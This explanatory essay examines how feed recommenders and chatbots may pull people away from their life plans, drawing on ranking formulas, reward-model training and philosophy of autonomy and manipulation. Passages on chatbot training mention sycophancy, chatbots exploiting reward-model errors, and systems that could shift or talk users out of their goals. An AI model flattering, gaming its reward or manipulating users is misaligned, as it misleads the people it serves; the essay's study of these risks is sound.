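# How recommender systems and persuasive AI can pull people away from their own life plans, and designs meant to prevent it

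## How recommenders and chatbots choose what to show and say

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a platform, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that replies to what a person writes or says. Both affect how people spend their time. Researchers in philosophy, computer science and law study whether they also affect which goals people pursue, and how developers could keep that influence from working against users.

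*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) tells the fictional story of Alice, who logs in to a social network one evening and scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and clubs. She grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two for a band she barely knows. Suppose, going beyond Graff's story, that Alice had kept those evenings free to learn Spanish. She starts opening the feed for a few minutes before each lesson, the few minutes become an hour, and by spring she has dropped the course without deciding to. Nobody lied to her or forced her, and she may well have enjoyed the concert.

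Learning Spanish was part of Alice's life plan, her idea of what she wants to do in life, which can change. When do recommenders and chatbots pull people away from such plans? People also drop projects for good reasons, so when is it wrong for these systems to pull them away? Can designers build systems that leave people freer to pursue the plans they have chosen, or even help them do so?

Billions of people use these systems. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) counts 5.81 billion social media users, about seven in ten people on Earth. Kemp (2026), who counted 5.79 billion in April, warns that these "user identities" may not all be separate people. Facebook and Instagram each have more than 3 billion users, according to Hutchinson's *Meta still has the widest social media reach* (2026). The world average for social media and short video is 19 hours and 18 minutes a week, or about two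 and three-quarter hours a day, according to *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Güneş. AI assistants are catching up fast. TRT Haber's *Türkiye’de sosyal medya kullanımı haftada 26 saati geçti* puts the monthly users of AI tools at 3.24 billion. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

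### The four stages of a recommender

Platforms keep their algorithms mostly secret. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a general picture from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found that platforms use much the same four-stage pipeline.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Moderation usually removes the same items for every user, while the later stages are personalized.

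The next stage, candidate generation, cuts the remaining pool to roughly 500 items that might interest one user. The pool can run to billions of items, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this step has to use little computation. Some platforms mostly collect recent posts from accounts that the user follows. Others run a small, fast model that approximates the larger model used in the next stage. If a Spanish lesson is not among the 500, later stages cannot add it back.

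In the ranking stage, a larger model scores each candidate for this user in this context, and the system sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score.

The ranking stage scores each item separately, so it can easily put ten near-identical posts at the top. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to prevent this. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalizes successive posts from the same author. The top items after re-ranking form the "slate", the set of items that the user sees. A separate recommender with its own objective adds advertisements to the slate, so in a real network the party photos and the concert advertisement on Alice's screen would probably come from two different systems. Graff acknowledges that the story's single algorithm is a simplification.

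The description dates from 2022, but it fits newer systems too. Mintlify-hosted documentation of X's published feed code describes separate components for filtering, scoring and selecting posts, and a weighted formula for the scores.

### The scoring formula

Most of what matters for Alice happens in that formula. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues. With P for "the probability of", it runs:

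score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The four positive terms measure engagement, meaning behaviour the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. The three negative terms serve as quality control.

Suppose a short language lesson and a clip from a friend's party have both reached the ranking stage for Alice, and neither triggers a negative term. The predictions in this table are invented.

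| Term | Weight | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points | Clip: prediction | Clip: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Expected viewing time | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **2.15** |

The clip scores much higher, so Alice sees it first. Viewing time supplies 1.60 of its 2.15 points. The quality penalty would cancel the clip's lead only if a classifier put the chance that it is clickbait at about 12 percent or more, and a friend's party video is not clickbait, fake news or low-quality news. The formula has no term for Alice's plan to study tonight.

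Platforms train models on records of past engagement to estimate how a particular user will respond to a particular item. Brown explains that these estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts, and compares the method to an actuary's. Alice gets party clips partly because people who behave like her watch them. Age, location and social connections can all count towards similarity, but past activity on the platform carries the most weight.

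These models are trained only to predict accurately. The platform's priorities enter through the weights it gives the predictions, which is what people usually mean when they say that a feed "optimizes for engagement". Someone who wants to change a feed could therefore keep the same predictions and change only the weights. According to Thorburn and colleagues, YouTube prioritizes watch time, while TikTok prioritizes time in the app and retention (whether users keep coming back). Some platforms give negative weights to signs of disapproval, such as a tap on "see fewer posts like this". Facebook personalizes its weights to each user. Companies also revise their weights when the interface changes. For example, people press a bigger like button more readily, so each like gives the platform less information.

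No real platform optimizes for engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues stress. A group writing in Lawfare goes further and argues that a focus on engagement misses how complex these systems are, since platforms also use the relevance and freshness of content and users' answers to surveys. Several of the group work on Instagram's policies, so they have an interest in the matter, but Thorburn and colleagues' independent account supports the basic fact. It is less clear how much difference the other signals make. Penalties for clickbait and fake accounts reduce both in a feed, but they don't make it more responsive to what a particular user is trying to do. Survey answers might, if the platform asks the right questions and gives the answers enough weight. In the systems that outsiders know about, the ranking score is still based mainly on engagement, and what people click on can differ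 from what they want on reflection.

Designers who drop engagement as a target have to replace it, because software of this kind has to optimize something. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that avoiding harm is not enough of a target either, since a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which of the remaining stories a news recommender should pick.

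### How human ratings train a chatbot

Chatbots are also trained towards a target, which developers usually express as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes during training. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward for a feed could be minutes of viewing, while much of a chatbot's reward comes from human judgments of its replies.

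Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then collect ratings, typically by having a rater read two replies to the same message and pick the better one.

People cannot rate the millions of replies that training requires, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each reply a number, r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

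P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. A one-point lead raises it to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities match the raters' choices. Then the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

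Besides human ratings, developers now use ratings that other AI models produce by applying written principles, and automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. No such check exists for advice about whether to keep studying Spanish. The reward for that advice largely reflects how good the reply looked to a reader at the time, and a rater who never hears from Alice again cannot know how the advice turned out. Raters also sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to a more accurate one. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

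### What a longer horizon adds

Everything so far concerns one step at a time: the next slate, the next reply. Reinforcement learning can also look further ahead. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps that a system takes into account when it chooses an action. Over a longer horizon the system maximizes a sum of rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

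Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

In another invented example, the reward is minutes of viewing. A party clip would keep Alice watching for 20 minutes tonight and leave her habits unchanged, so she would also watch for 20 minutes on each of the next two evenings. The first episode of a series would keep her watching for only 10 minutes tonight, but it would get her interested, and she would watch for 40 minutes on each of the next two evenings. A system with a horizon of one evening picks the clip, because 20 minutes is more than 10. With a horizon of three evenings and γ at 0.9, the clip is worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2 and the episode is worth 10 + 36 + 32.4 = 78.4, so the system picks the episode.

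The system chooses the episode because of its effect on Alice. A one-step system can change people too, but only as a by-product, since its objective doesn't reward the change. An objective with a longer horizon rewards whatever brings her back, including a shift in what she likes.

That need not be bad for her. If people who make progress in Spanish keep their subscriptions for years, a recommender with a long horizon could favour the lesson over the clip. Subscription services have a commercial reason to care about long-term outcomes, although Stray and colleagues found in 2022 that recommenders struggled with them. Companies can also look ahead more crudely by keeping the one-step formula and choosing its weights to raise retention, as Google and LinkedIn have done, according to Thorburn and colleagues.

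Chatbot developers face the same choice. They can reward single replies, whole conversations, or whether the user returns the following week, and each of these would encourage somewhat different behaviour.

### Arguing, advising and remembering

A feed mostly arranges things that other people have made. Alice's feed showed her parties without giving her an argument for going to one. A chatbot writes new text for her situation. If she writes that she is tired and thinking of giving up Spanish, it can argue for stopping or carrying on, suggest a lighter timetable, and answer her objections for as long as she raises them.

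Alice has one advantage over users of a feed, who can rarely find out why an item appeared. She can ask a chatbot for its reasons and dispute them. Brown argues that recommendations help people more when they know the reasons behind them. But the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its advice, and a fluent argument can persuade her even if it is weak.

The two kinds of system also have different information to work with. A feed infers Alice's interests from her behaviour and that of people like her, whereas she can tell a chatbot that she wants to speak Spanish by the summer. Many chatbots can now store details from earlier conversations, so one could bring up in March a goal that she mentioned in January. A chatbot could use these details to help her stick to the plan, or to find the argument most likely to talk her out of it.

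People already ask AI questions like these. Kemp reports a late 2025 survey of more than 240,000 people aged 16 and over in 54 large economies. Among those who used AI, 37.8 percent used it to get advice on problems and 37.0 percent to learn or improve skills. Advice was the second most common purpose, after finding information. It was popular in every age group, while interest in learning skills declined with age.

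## What a life plan is, and why developing one's talents belongs to it

Alice kept some evenings free because she wanted to speak Spanish by the summer, and perhaps because she had a vague idea of working abroad one day. She never wrote down a life plan. Whether she had one anyway depends on what the term means, and philosophers have used it in more than one way.

### Plans people have and plans they would choose

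The phrase goes back at least to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who in *On Liberty* (1859) listed what a person needs to choose a plan of life and keep to it: observation to see what is possible, judgment to foresee where it leads, and, after deciding, "firmness and self-control" to keep to the decision. Mill didn't define the plan itself.

The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, used the idea of a life plan to explain what is good for a person. For Rawls, a rational plan must fit the principles of rational choice, given the person's whole situation. Of the plans that fit, it must also be the one the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", that is, knowing all the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences.

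Some of the principles are simple. If Alice can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and something else besides, she should go to Paris. If she can do the same things in both cities but is more likely to succeed in Paris, she should also go to Paris. Usually, though, these tests leave several plans, none better than the rest, so she has to ask herself what she wants most.

A life plan in Rawls's sense is vague about the distant future, and people fill in the details as they learn more. He denied that he had in mind a "detailed blueprint" for a whole life. People who don't yet know which of several things they will want should, other things equal, keep all of them possible. They should also stop deliberating once a better plan would no longer be worth the effort of finding it.

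Rawls's rational plan is the hypothetical one that Alice would choose under ideal conditions, whether or not she has ever thought about it. The philosopher Diana Meyers, whom Graff quotes, defined a life plan as "a conception of what a person wants to do in life", which is something a person actually has. The two plans can differ. Suppose a fully informed Alice would choose more music and less language study than she now plans. A feed that draws her to concerts would bring her closer to her good as Rawls defines it but pull her away from the plan she has. A designer who wanted to serve Alice's hypothetical plan would have to guess at it, but she can tell the designer about her actual one.

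Joseph Raz, also quoted by Graff, linked such plans to personal autonomy, writing that an autonomous person is "(part) author" of their own life. Nobody is the sole author, since even the choice of a profession depends on training, jobs and customs that other people have built, as Steinfath (2023) points out in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*. Raz added that commitments create reasons. Before Alice took up Spanish, she had several equally good ways to spend a Tuesday evening. Committing to Spanish gave her a new reason to study.

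In his idealized account of rational choice, Rawls also assumed that a rational person who has settled on a plan can "resist present temptations and distractions". This assumption is the most doubtful part of the account for someone with a phone within reach.

### Three arguments for developing talents

A life plan as described so far doesn't have to include learning anything, so Alice could plan a life of parties. Mill, Kant and Rawls each argued for developing one's abilities, but their arguments support rather different conclusions.

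Mill argued from the effects of choosing:

1. Judgment, perception and self-control improve only with use, as muscles do.
2. People use them when they make choices, and someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice.
3. Choosing a plan of life uses all of them.
4. Having well-developed faculties is part of living well, and not just a means to it.

People therefore do better to choose their own plans, even when custom would have led them to equally good ones. Mill accepted the awkward consequence that a person could be guided safely along a good path and still lose something. If a chatbot worked out a better timetable and career for Alice than she could have, she would miss the practice of planning them herself.

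The weak point is the claim about custom, since people can follow a custom after thinking it over. Mill himself preferred an "intelligent following of custom" to the blind kind. His argument also covers only the abilities that people use in choosing. It gives Alice no reason to learn Spanish or any other special skill. Mill relied on an image to support the broader ideal of developing one's talents, comparing human nature to a tree that needs to grow on all sides rather than a machine built to a model.

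Immanuel Kant reached a stricter conclusion in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagined a man who has a useful talent but lives comfortably and would rather enjoy himself than train it.

1. People may act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow.
2. A world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist.
3. No rational person could will such a world, however, because rational people necessarily want their abilities developed. Abilities serve all sorts of purposes that they may come to have.

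So the man has a duty to develop his talent. The commentary *About the Groundwork* classes this as an imperfect duty to oneself. Perfect duties allow no exceptions for inclination, but an imperfect duty leaves some latitude, so Alice may choose languages over the piano and take Saturdays off.

Kant's argument depends on a claim about what rational people necessarily want, and that claim is open to doubt. Training takes years, and someone could know exactly how good a violinist she might become and still sensibly prefer to spend the time with her children. A weaker version of the argument avoids this objection. Abilities are useful whatever people turn out to want, so those who don't yet know what they want have good reason to develop some.

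Rawls relied on psychology instead of duty. What he called the Aristotelian Principle holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the further they have developed an ability or the more complex it is. Someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. His argument then runs:

1. The Aristotelian Principle is true of most people.
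2. A rational plan takes account of what people enjoy.
3. Other people admire skill and often benefit from it, so they tend to support those who develop it.

Almost every rational plan will therefore include training some abilities.

Rawls pictured activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before and adds more. For someone learning Spanish, the chain might run from ordering coffee to holding a conversation to telling a joke. People tend to move up a chain until the strain of learning the next activity outweighs the added enjoyment, or until continuing would take time from a chain they like better. If enjoyment grows too slowly, they give up early and never acquire the desires that greater skill would have brought.

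That describes Alice's difficulty well. Three weeks into the course, she has most of the strain and little of the pleasure, while watching a party clip takes no effort. But Rawls also noticed a "companion effect," in which watching skilled people makes us want to do what they do. A feed that showed her learners chatting happily in Spanish might keep her going.

Rawls supported the principle with everyday experience, the play of children and animals, and a suggestion about natural selection. He did not claim that everybody fits it. He imagined a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks, and accepted that counting grass is this man's good. So developing talents belongs to most people's plans because of what most people are like, not because the definition of a plan requires it.

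### People whose plans are still unformed

A child may not yet have a life plan that anyone could pull her away from. But in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that other people can violate some rights years before the child is old enough to exercise them. A toddler can't choose a career yet, for example, but her parents could raise her so that only one is open to her at eighteen. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", which adults must protect until the child can use them.

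He discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which Amish parents won the right to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. An education that stops there may prepare a child well for Amish farming but badly for medicine or engineering. The right to an open future requires an education broad enough for the grown child to choose a life that suits her abilities and temperament.

Taken literally, a child's right to have every option kept open is impossible to satisfy. Time spent practising the piano can't be spent playing football, and a child who samples everything may become good at nothing. Some options, such as professional ballet, stay open only to those who start early and give up others. A sensible version of the right therefore protects a reasonable range of options and the general abilities that most plans need, such as reading and reasoning.

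There is also a circularity, which Feinberg recognized, in asking parents to respect the choices of a future adult whose tastes they are now forming. He replied that children show their own inclinations from early on and increasingly shape themselves, so parents can follow the child's lead.

Feinberg was writing about parents and the state, but his reasoning applies to any influence strong enough to narrow what a young person learns to do before she has had a chance to choose. If a teenager has no settled plan, we can still judge her feed by which skills and interests she is gaining or losing.

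### Objections to planning a life

The philosopher Charles Larmore thinks the ideal of a planned life is a mistake. His main complaint is that even a life that went perfectly to plan would be poorer for it. In a passage that Steinfath quotes, he writes that being surprised "by a good of which we had no inkling" is part of what makes life worth living.

Richard Kraut, reviewing Larmore's *The Autonomy of Morality*, agrees with Larmore about surprises, and says parents shouldn't want to know in every detail how their children will turn out. But he denies that this refutes Rawls, because Rawls's rational plan is only the plan someone would choose. Parents can say afterwards that they would have planned for the child they got, had they foreseen it and had planning been necessary. This argument saves Rawls's definition of a person's good but gives less support to the practical advice to make plans,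 because a plan that Alice only would have made cannot guide her when she is deciding how to spend an evening.

Mintoff (2009) defends the advice to plan one's life, though he accepts that some unplanned lives go as well as any planned one. He argues that planning is wise because most people cannot count on being lucky. A planner can still be surprised and change course, since a plan can be revised when something important changes. He adds that new discoveries become less useful with age, when there is no longer time to pursue them in depth. Planning does not rule out love either. A plan can restrain a passion it did not produce, much as a gardener lets trees grow naturally but cuts back those that overshadow the rest.

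Steinfath objects on different grounds that planners treat the present as preparation for the future and take their current preferences too much for granted. He puts more weight on "ways of being", such as being generous or being a good teacher, which people practise every day and never complete. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats life as a list of targets. It applies less to Meyers's looser idea, since being a good teacher can itself be what a person wants to do in life.

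In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson argues against the claims that people normally experience their lives as a story and that they must do so to live well. He distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who feel that their present self existed in the distant past and will exist in the future, from "Episodic" people, who have little or no such feeling. He counts himself, Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic, and insists that Episodic people can flourish.

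Strawson's evidence is introspection and the writings of others, so it cannot show how common Episodic people are, though he suspects they are the minority. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson has limited the narrative view without offering a valid alternative. Still, even a few happy Episodic people would show that a good life doesn't require seeing one's life as a story.

Episodic people can still have plans. Strawson knows that he is one continuous human being, and he has some practical concern for his future. An Episodic Alice could enrol in a course and turn up for it. She could even become fluent without thinking of her life as a story, much as a musician, in Strawson's comparison, draws on years of practice without explicitly remembering it.

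A life plan can therefore be loose, include several aims and change over time. Mintoff compares a life with several aims to a triathlon, in which the athlete decides how hard to swim with the cycling and running in mind. But if a plan can be vague and can change at any time, whatever Alice ends up doing might count as her new plan, and nothing could ever pull her away from her plan. Graff's condition that choices should cohere with commitments sets a limit. Alice may drop Spanish whenever she likes, as long as she does so knowingly.

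### Plans that change the person

Some plans alter what the planner wants. Rawls allowed for this: anyone who chooses a profession also chooses, in part, which desires they will have later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such choices are harder than they look. A standard way to evaluate an option is to add up its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

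value of an option = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome and v₁ is how much the person would value it. Suppose the option is having a first child. Paul argues that people cannot know beforehand what it will be like for them, so they cannot fill in the v's. Parenthood may also change what they care about, and then it is unclear whether their earlier or later values should count. The same difficulty affects Rawls's ideal chooser, who is supposed to imagine every future accurately.

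One answer is to ask parents. If most parents who resemble Alice are glad they had children, that is evidence that she would be too. Paul replies that a person who relies only on such statistics is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what her new life and new self would be like. Recommenders raise the same worry because they also predict from the behaviour of similar people. The worry is mild for most plans because people can try them and stop, as Alice could after a month of Spanish but not after having a child.

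Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) deals with slower changes. Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so she can't act on a music lover's reasons, but she isn't there just for the grade either. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a value she grasps only partly and is trying to grasp better. If such a value couldn't give her a reason, nobody could rationally set out to acquire a new taste or calling.

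People's aspirations are hard to infer from their behaviour. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* argues that behaviour reveals who people have been, not who they are trying to be. This is slightly too strong, because someone who wants to learn Spanish does search for lessons and start them. But she also skips many, and a model trained on her record may learn more from the skipped lessons than from her searches and the lessons she started.

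### A drifter, a dutiful daughter and a change of mind

Mintoff describes an easy-going man who spends his whole life in one community and, without much forethought, acquires a job, a wife and children that happen to suit him. Rawls would call him fortunate, because he has hit on a life he might have chosen with full information. Although the man is happy, Mill would regret his unused faculties, and by Raz's standard he is less the author of his life than he could be. A feed cannot pull him away from a plan he doesn't have, so anyone who objects to its influence on him must appeal to something else, such as his welfare or his ability to form a plan later.

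Suppose a daughter trains as a pharmacist because her father always meant her to take over the shop. Mill would suspect that she had let others choose for her. But Mintoff defends ready-made lives because other people have tried them, which makes it easier to find out how they turn out. Mill himself wrote that a coat will fit if it is made to measure or if the buyer can choose from a whole warehouse. If the daughter has looked at other lives, could leave, and still wants the shop, the plan is hers, even though her father thought of it first. If he kept the alternatives from her, Feinberg's objection applies even if she is contented.

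Suppose a student who has planned for years to become a surgeon spends a month in an operating theatre, dislikes the work and decides to teach biology instead. She loses none of her autonomy, because she changed her plan in response to something relevant she had learned, as a revisable plan is meant to allow. Alice, by contrast, dropped Spanish without deciding to and without learning anything that counted against it.

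Alice's case is harder if she discovers at the concert that she loves live music and gives up Spanish, this time deliberately, to join a choir. An advertising system promoted the concert to her because she was likely to buy a ticket. But she tried the music, liked it and made up her mind, so her new plan is her own, just as the student's is. This doesn't settle whether the system treated her properly.

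## When influence on a person's choices is wrong

Joining the choir was Alice's own decision, even though an advertising system picked the concert that led her to it. The system may still have wronged her. People can be glad of a marriage that began with a lie without excusing the lie. A person can also be wronged without losing any autonomy. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish being autonomous in fact from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A website designed to trick visitors violates that right even when experienced visitors see through the trick.

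Philosophers call most wrongful influence "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a moral reason against it that a stronger reason can override. Lying to a drunk friend about where his car keys are is pro tanto wrong but may still be the right thing to do.

The usual moral objection to steering people with algorithms is that it manipulates them. Graff finds this objection hard to apply to social media, and Brown thinks there is a deeper problem behind it.

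### Manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and is unwilling to force her. He can still exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

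Robert Noggle gave what Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* (2021) calls the most influential account of manipulation. According to Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals: that beliefs should be true and relevant, that desires should respond to reasons, and that emotions should suit the situation. Whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own view of these ideals. A friend who cites a horoscope to urge Alice to stay at home is manipulating her if the friend thinks horoscopes are nonsense, but not if the friend trusts them.

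Marcia Baron looks at character instead of single acts. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, that of steering other people too much. The opposite vice, which she calls isolationism, is influencing them too little. Manipulative people have the wrong attitude, because they do not see others as able to make their own decisions.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weak point in how someone decides, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion are open. Someone being mugged, for example, knows what the mugger wants. Deception is one kind of manipulation. "Nudges", which are changes to the setting of a choice meant to improve the outcome, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label only informs people,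 but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though the benefit may justify it.

Online platforms are well suited to this kind of influence because they record what tempts each user and continually adjust to it. In 2017 *The Australian* reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using the information to target advertisements.

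But manipulation is not always hidden. People usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that a tactic the target sees through is only attempted manipulation. But nagging works because people notice it, so it is hard to call it only an attempt. Their definition does fit part of Alice's case, though. She could see that the concert advertisement was an advertisement, but she couldn't see why it arrived straight after the party photos.

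### Looking for the manipulator

All these accounts require an intention or something close to it, although Baron allows that it may be subconscious. When a learned algorithm selects the advertisement, it is hard to say who or what has that intention. Graff considers the company, its employees and the algorithm itself as candidates.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend. Even if it can, outsiders have to infer its intentions from its decisions and carefully managed public statements. Nys and Engelen see a sign of manipulative intent in Google's advice that app makers consider several "monetization models" to maximize revenue. Graff replies that we can't infer from a company's desire for revenue what kind of influence it uses to get it.

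The employees may be innocent too. An engineer who trains a model to predict clicks may never have thought about insecure people on weekday evenings. A company as a whole can be able to foresee a harm that no individual employee could. The claim that software has intentions is so controversial that critics of social media would be unwise to rest their case on it.

Intention is easier to identify once a company knows what its system does. If staff report that the system sells concert tickets mainly to people who feel lonely, and managers leave it running for that reason, their intention is fairly clear. The manipulation accounts give grounds for condemning that company, but they are harder to apply to a company where nobody checked what the system was doing.

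Graff uses another version of the case to argue that influence can spoil someone's reasoning without being manipulative if the intention is missing. Alice has been looking at the same photos and feels just as insecure, but instead of seeing an advertisement, she gets a message from her friend Brandon asking whether she would like to go to the concert. Her decision may be no better reasoned than before, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know what state she was in.

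Pepp and colleagues, who outline their view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, try to define manipulation without requiring intention or counting Brandon as a manipulator. They keep the idea that manipulation tends to bypass rational decision-making, but add that a person or machine manipulates only if it behaves as it does partly because such behaviour tends to influence people in that way. Brandon doesn't meet this condition, because he would have sent the same message to a cheerful Alice. The advertisement does, since in Graff's story it appeared when it did because the algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. Even something without a mind or intentions can meet the condition. A bee orchid, for example, looks like a bee because that look fooled bees into pollinating its ancestors.

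Graff thinks the test that Pepp and colleagues propose is a step in the right direction but objects that usually nobody can explain why a deep neural network, a large model that has learned its own patterns from data, produced a particular feed. That objection holds for a single evening, when Alice may have seen the advertisement because she was insecure or because she had bought tickets before. But engineers know that training rewarded clicks, and experiments could show whether the system gets more clicks from insecure users. The test may therefore work for a platform's general practice even when it fails for one user on one night.

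### Graff's argument from risk

Graff sets intentions aside and compares wrongful online influence to negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it.
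2. People are autonomous to the extent that they can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their commitments and life plans.
3. Algorithms trained to maximize viewing time and clicks predictably put both of these at risk.
4. The companies that run such algorithms could refrain from doing so.

These companies therefore act wrongly, even if nobody in them means any harm.

A good reason, in the sense of the second premise, is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. My toothache gives me a good reason to visit a dentist who can relieve it. If I don't know that she bribed her way through dental school and can't help me, I only think I have a good reason to visit her. Autonomy requires acting for good reasons, not merely on impulse or for reasons we mistakenly think we have.

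Good reasons are not enough for Graff, who also requires that a person's choices cohere with her commitments. Alice lost that coherence when she let her Spanish lapse. In Graff's own story, Alice means to learn French, and her decision may rest only on a vague feeling that it would be a good idea. A single night at a concert hardly matters, but a long run of evenings spent for reasons unconnected to her commitments would matter.

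Influence can damage a person's abilities, or it can create circumstances in which even a capable person is likely to fail. Combined with the two conditions, this gives Graff four ways to undermine autonomy:

| | Acting for good reasons | Coherence with commitments and plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage to abilities** | Weakening people's capacity to deliberate or to tell true from false | Weakening people's capacity to form projects and stick to them, for instance by lowering their self-esteem |
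| **Bad circumstances** | Passing off something that is no reason as a reason, as fake news does | Tempting people strongly with reasons that don't fit their projects, for instance by playing on a passing mood |

Alice's concert belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. She had a real reason to go, but a passing mood made it seem strong. A system can create such a mood, as the party photos did, or detect one with another cause and time the advertisement to match. Once the insecurity fades, she may feel that the decision was never really hers.

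Graff supports the third premise by noting that platforms train these models to favor whatever produces clicks and viewing time, whether or not it gives the user a reason. Scrolling and cursor movements can also reveal a user's state of mind more precisely than most people could read it. Human moderators can remove some falsehoods, but they can't protect Alice from an advertisement timed to her bad evenings unless they know about those evenings, which would invade her privacy.

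Graff argues that the platform doesn't need to know that Alice is learning French to wrong her. A company can predict that the reasons that sell tickets will seldom match its users' own projects, just as a builder can predict that a weak roof will hurt someone without knowing who. Brandon did nothing wrong because he had no grounds to foresee any risk. But if he learned that Alice studied on Tuesdays and felt low after scrolling, and kept inviting her out at exactly those moments, he would be in much the same position as the platform.

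The fourth premise holds only if a company that runs a recommender can influence people in a less risky way. As Stray and colleagues argued, a recommender has to optimize something, so the company cannot avoid influencing people altogether.

### How much autonomy there was to lose

Nys and Engelen object that accounts like Graff's assume people would have acted autonomously if the platform had left them alone. People often wouldn't have, because accidents of their surroundings lead them away from good reasons all the time. Bonicalzi and colleagues review psychological research that similarly suggests trivial features of a situation, such as how someone words an option, can affect what people choose, though they note that many of the individual results are contested.

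Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so social media can reduce it even in people who had less than they thought. Graff also replies that exposing people to a risk can be wrong even without proof that it harmed any particular person, as when someone exposes tenants to asbestos. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passengers on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to shove a rival out of the door just before it closes.

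The subway case shows that the accidental influences already around us don't excuse deliberate influence, but not that algorithmic feeds make people less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Graff accepts that the asbestos comparison fails unless feeds do this. Life without recommenders has its own distractions and pressures, including friends like Brandon. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that filtering can help people who face too many options choose in line with their own goals. A feed may therefore be an improvement for some of these people.

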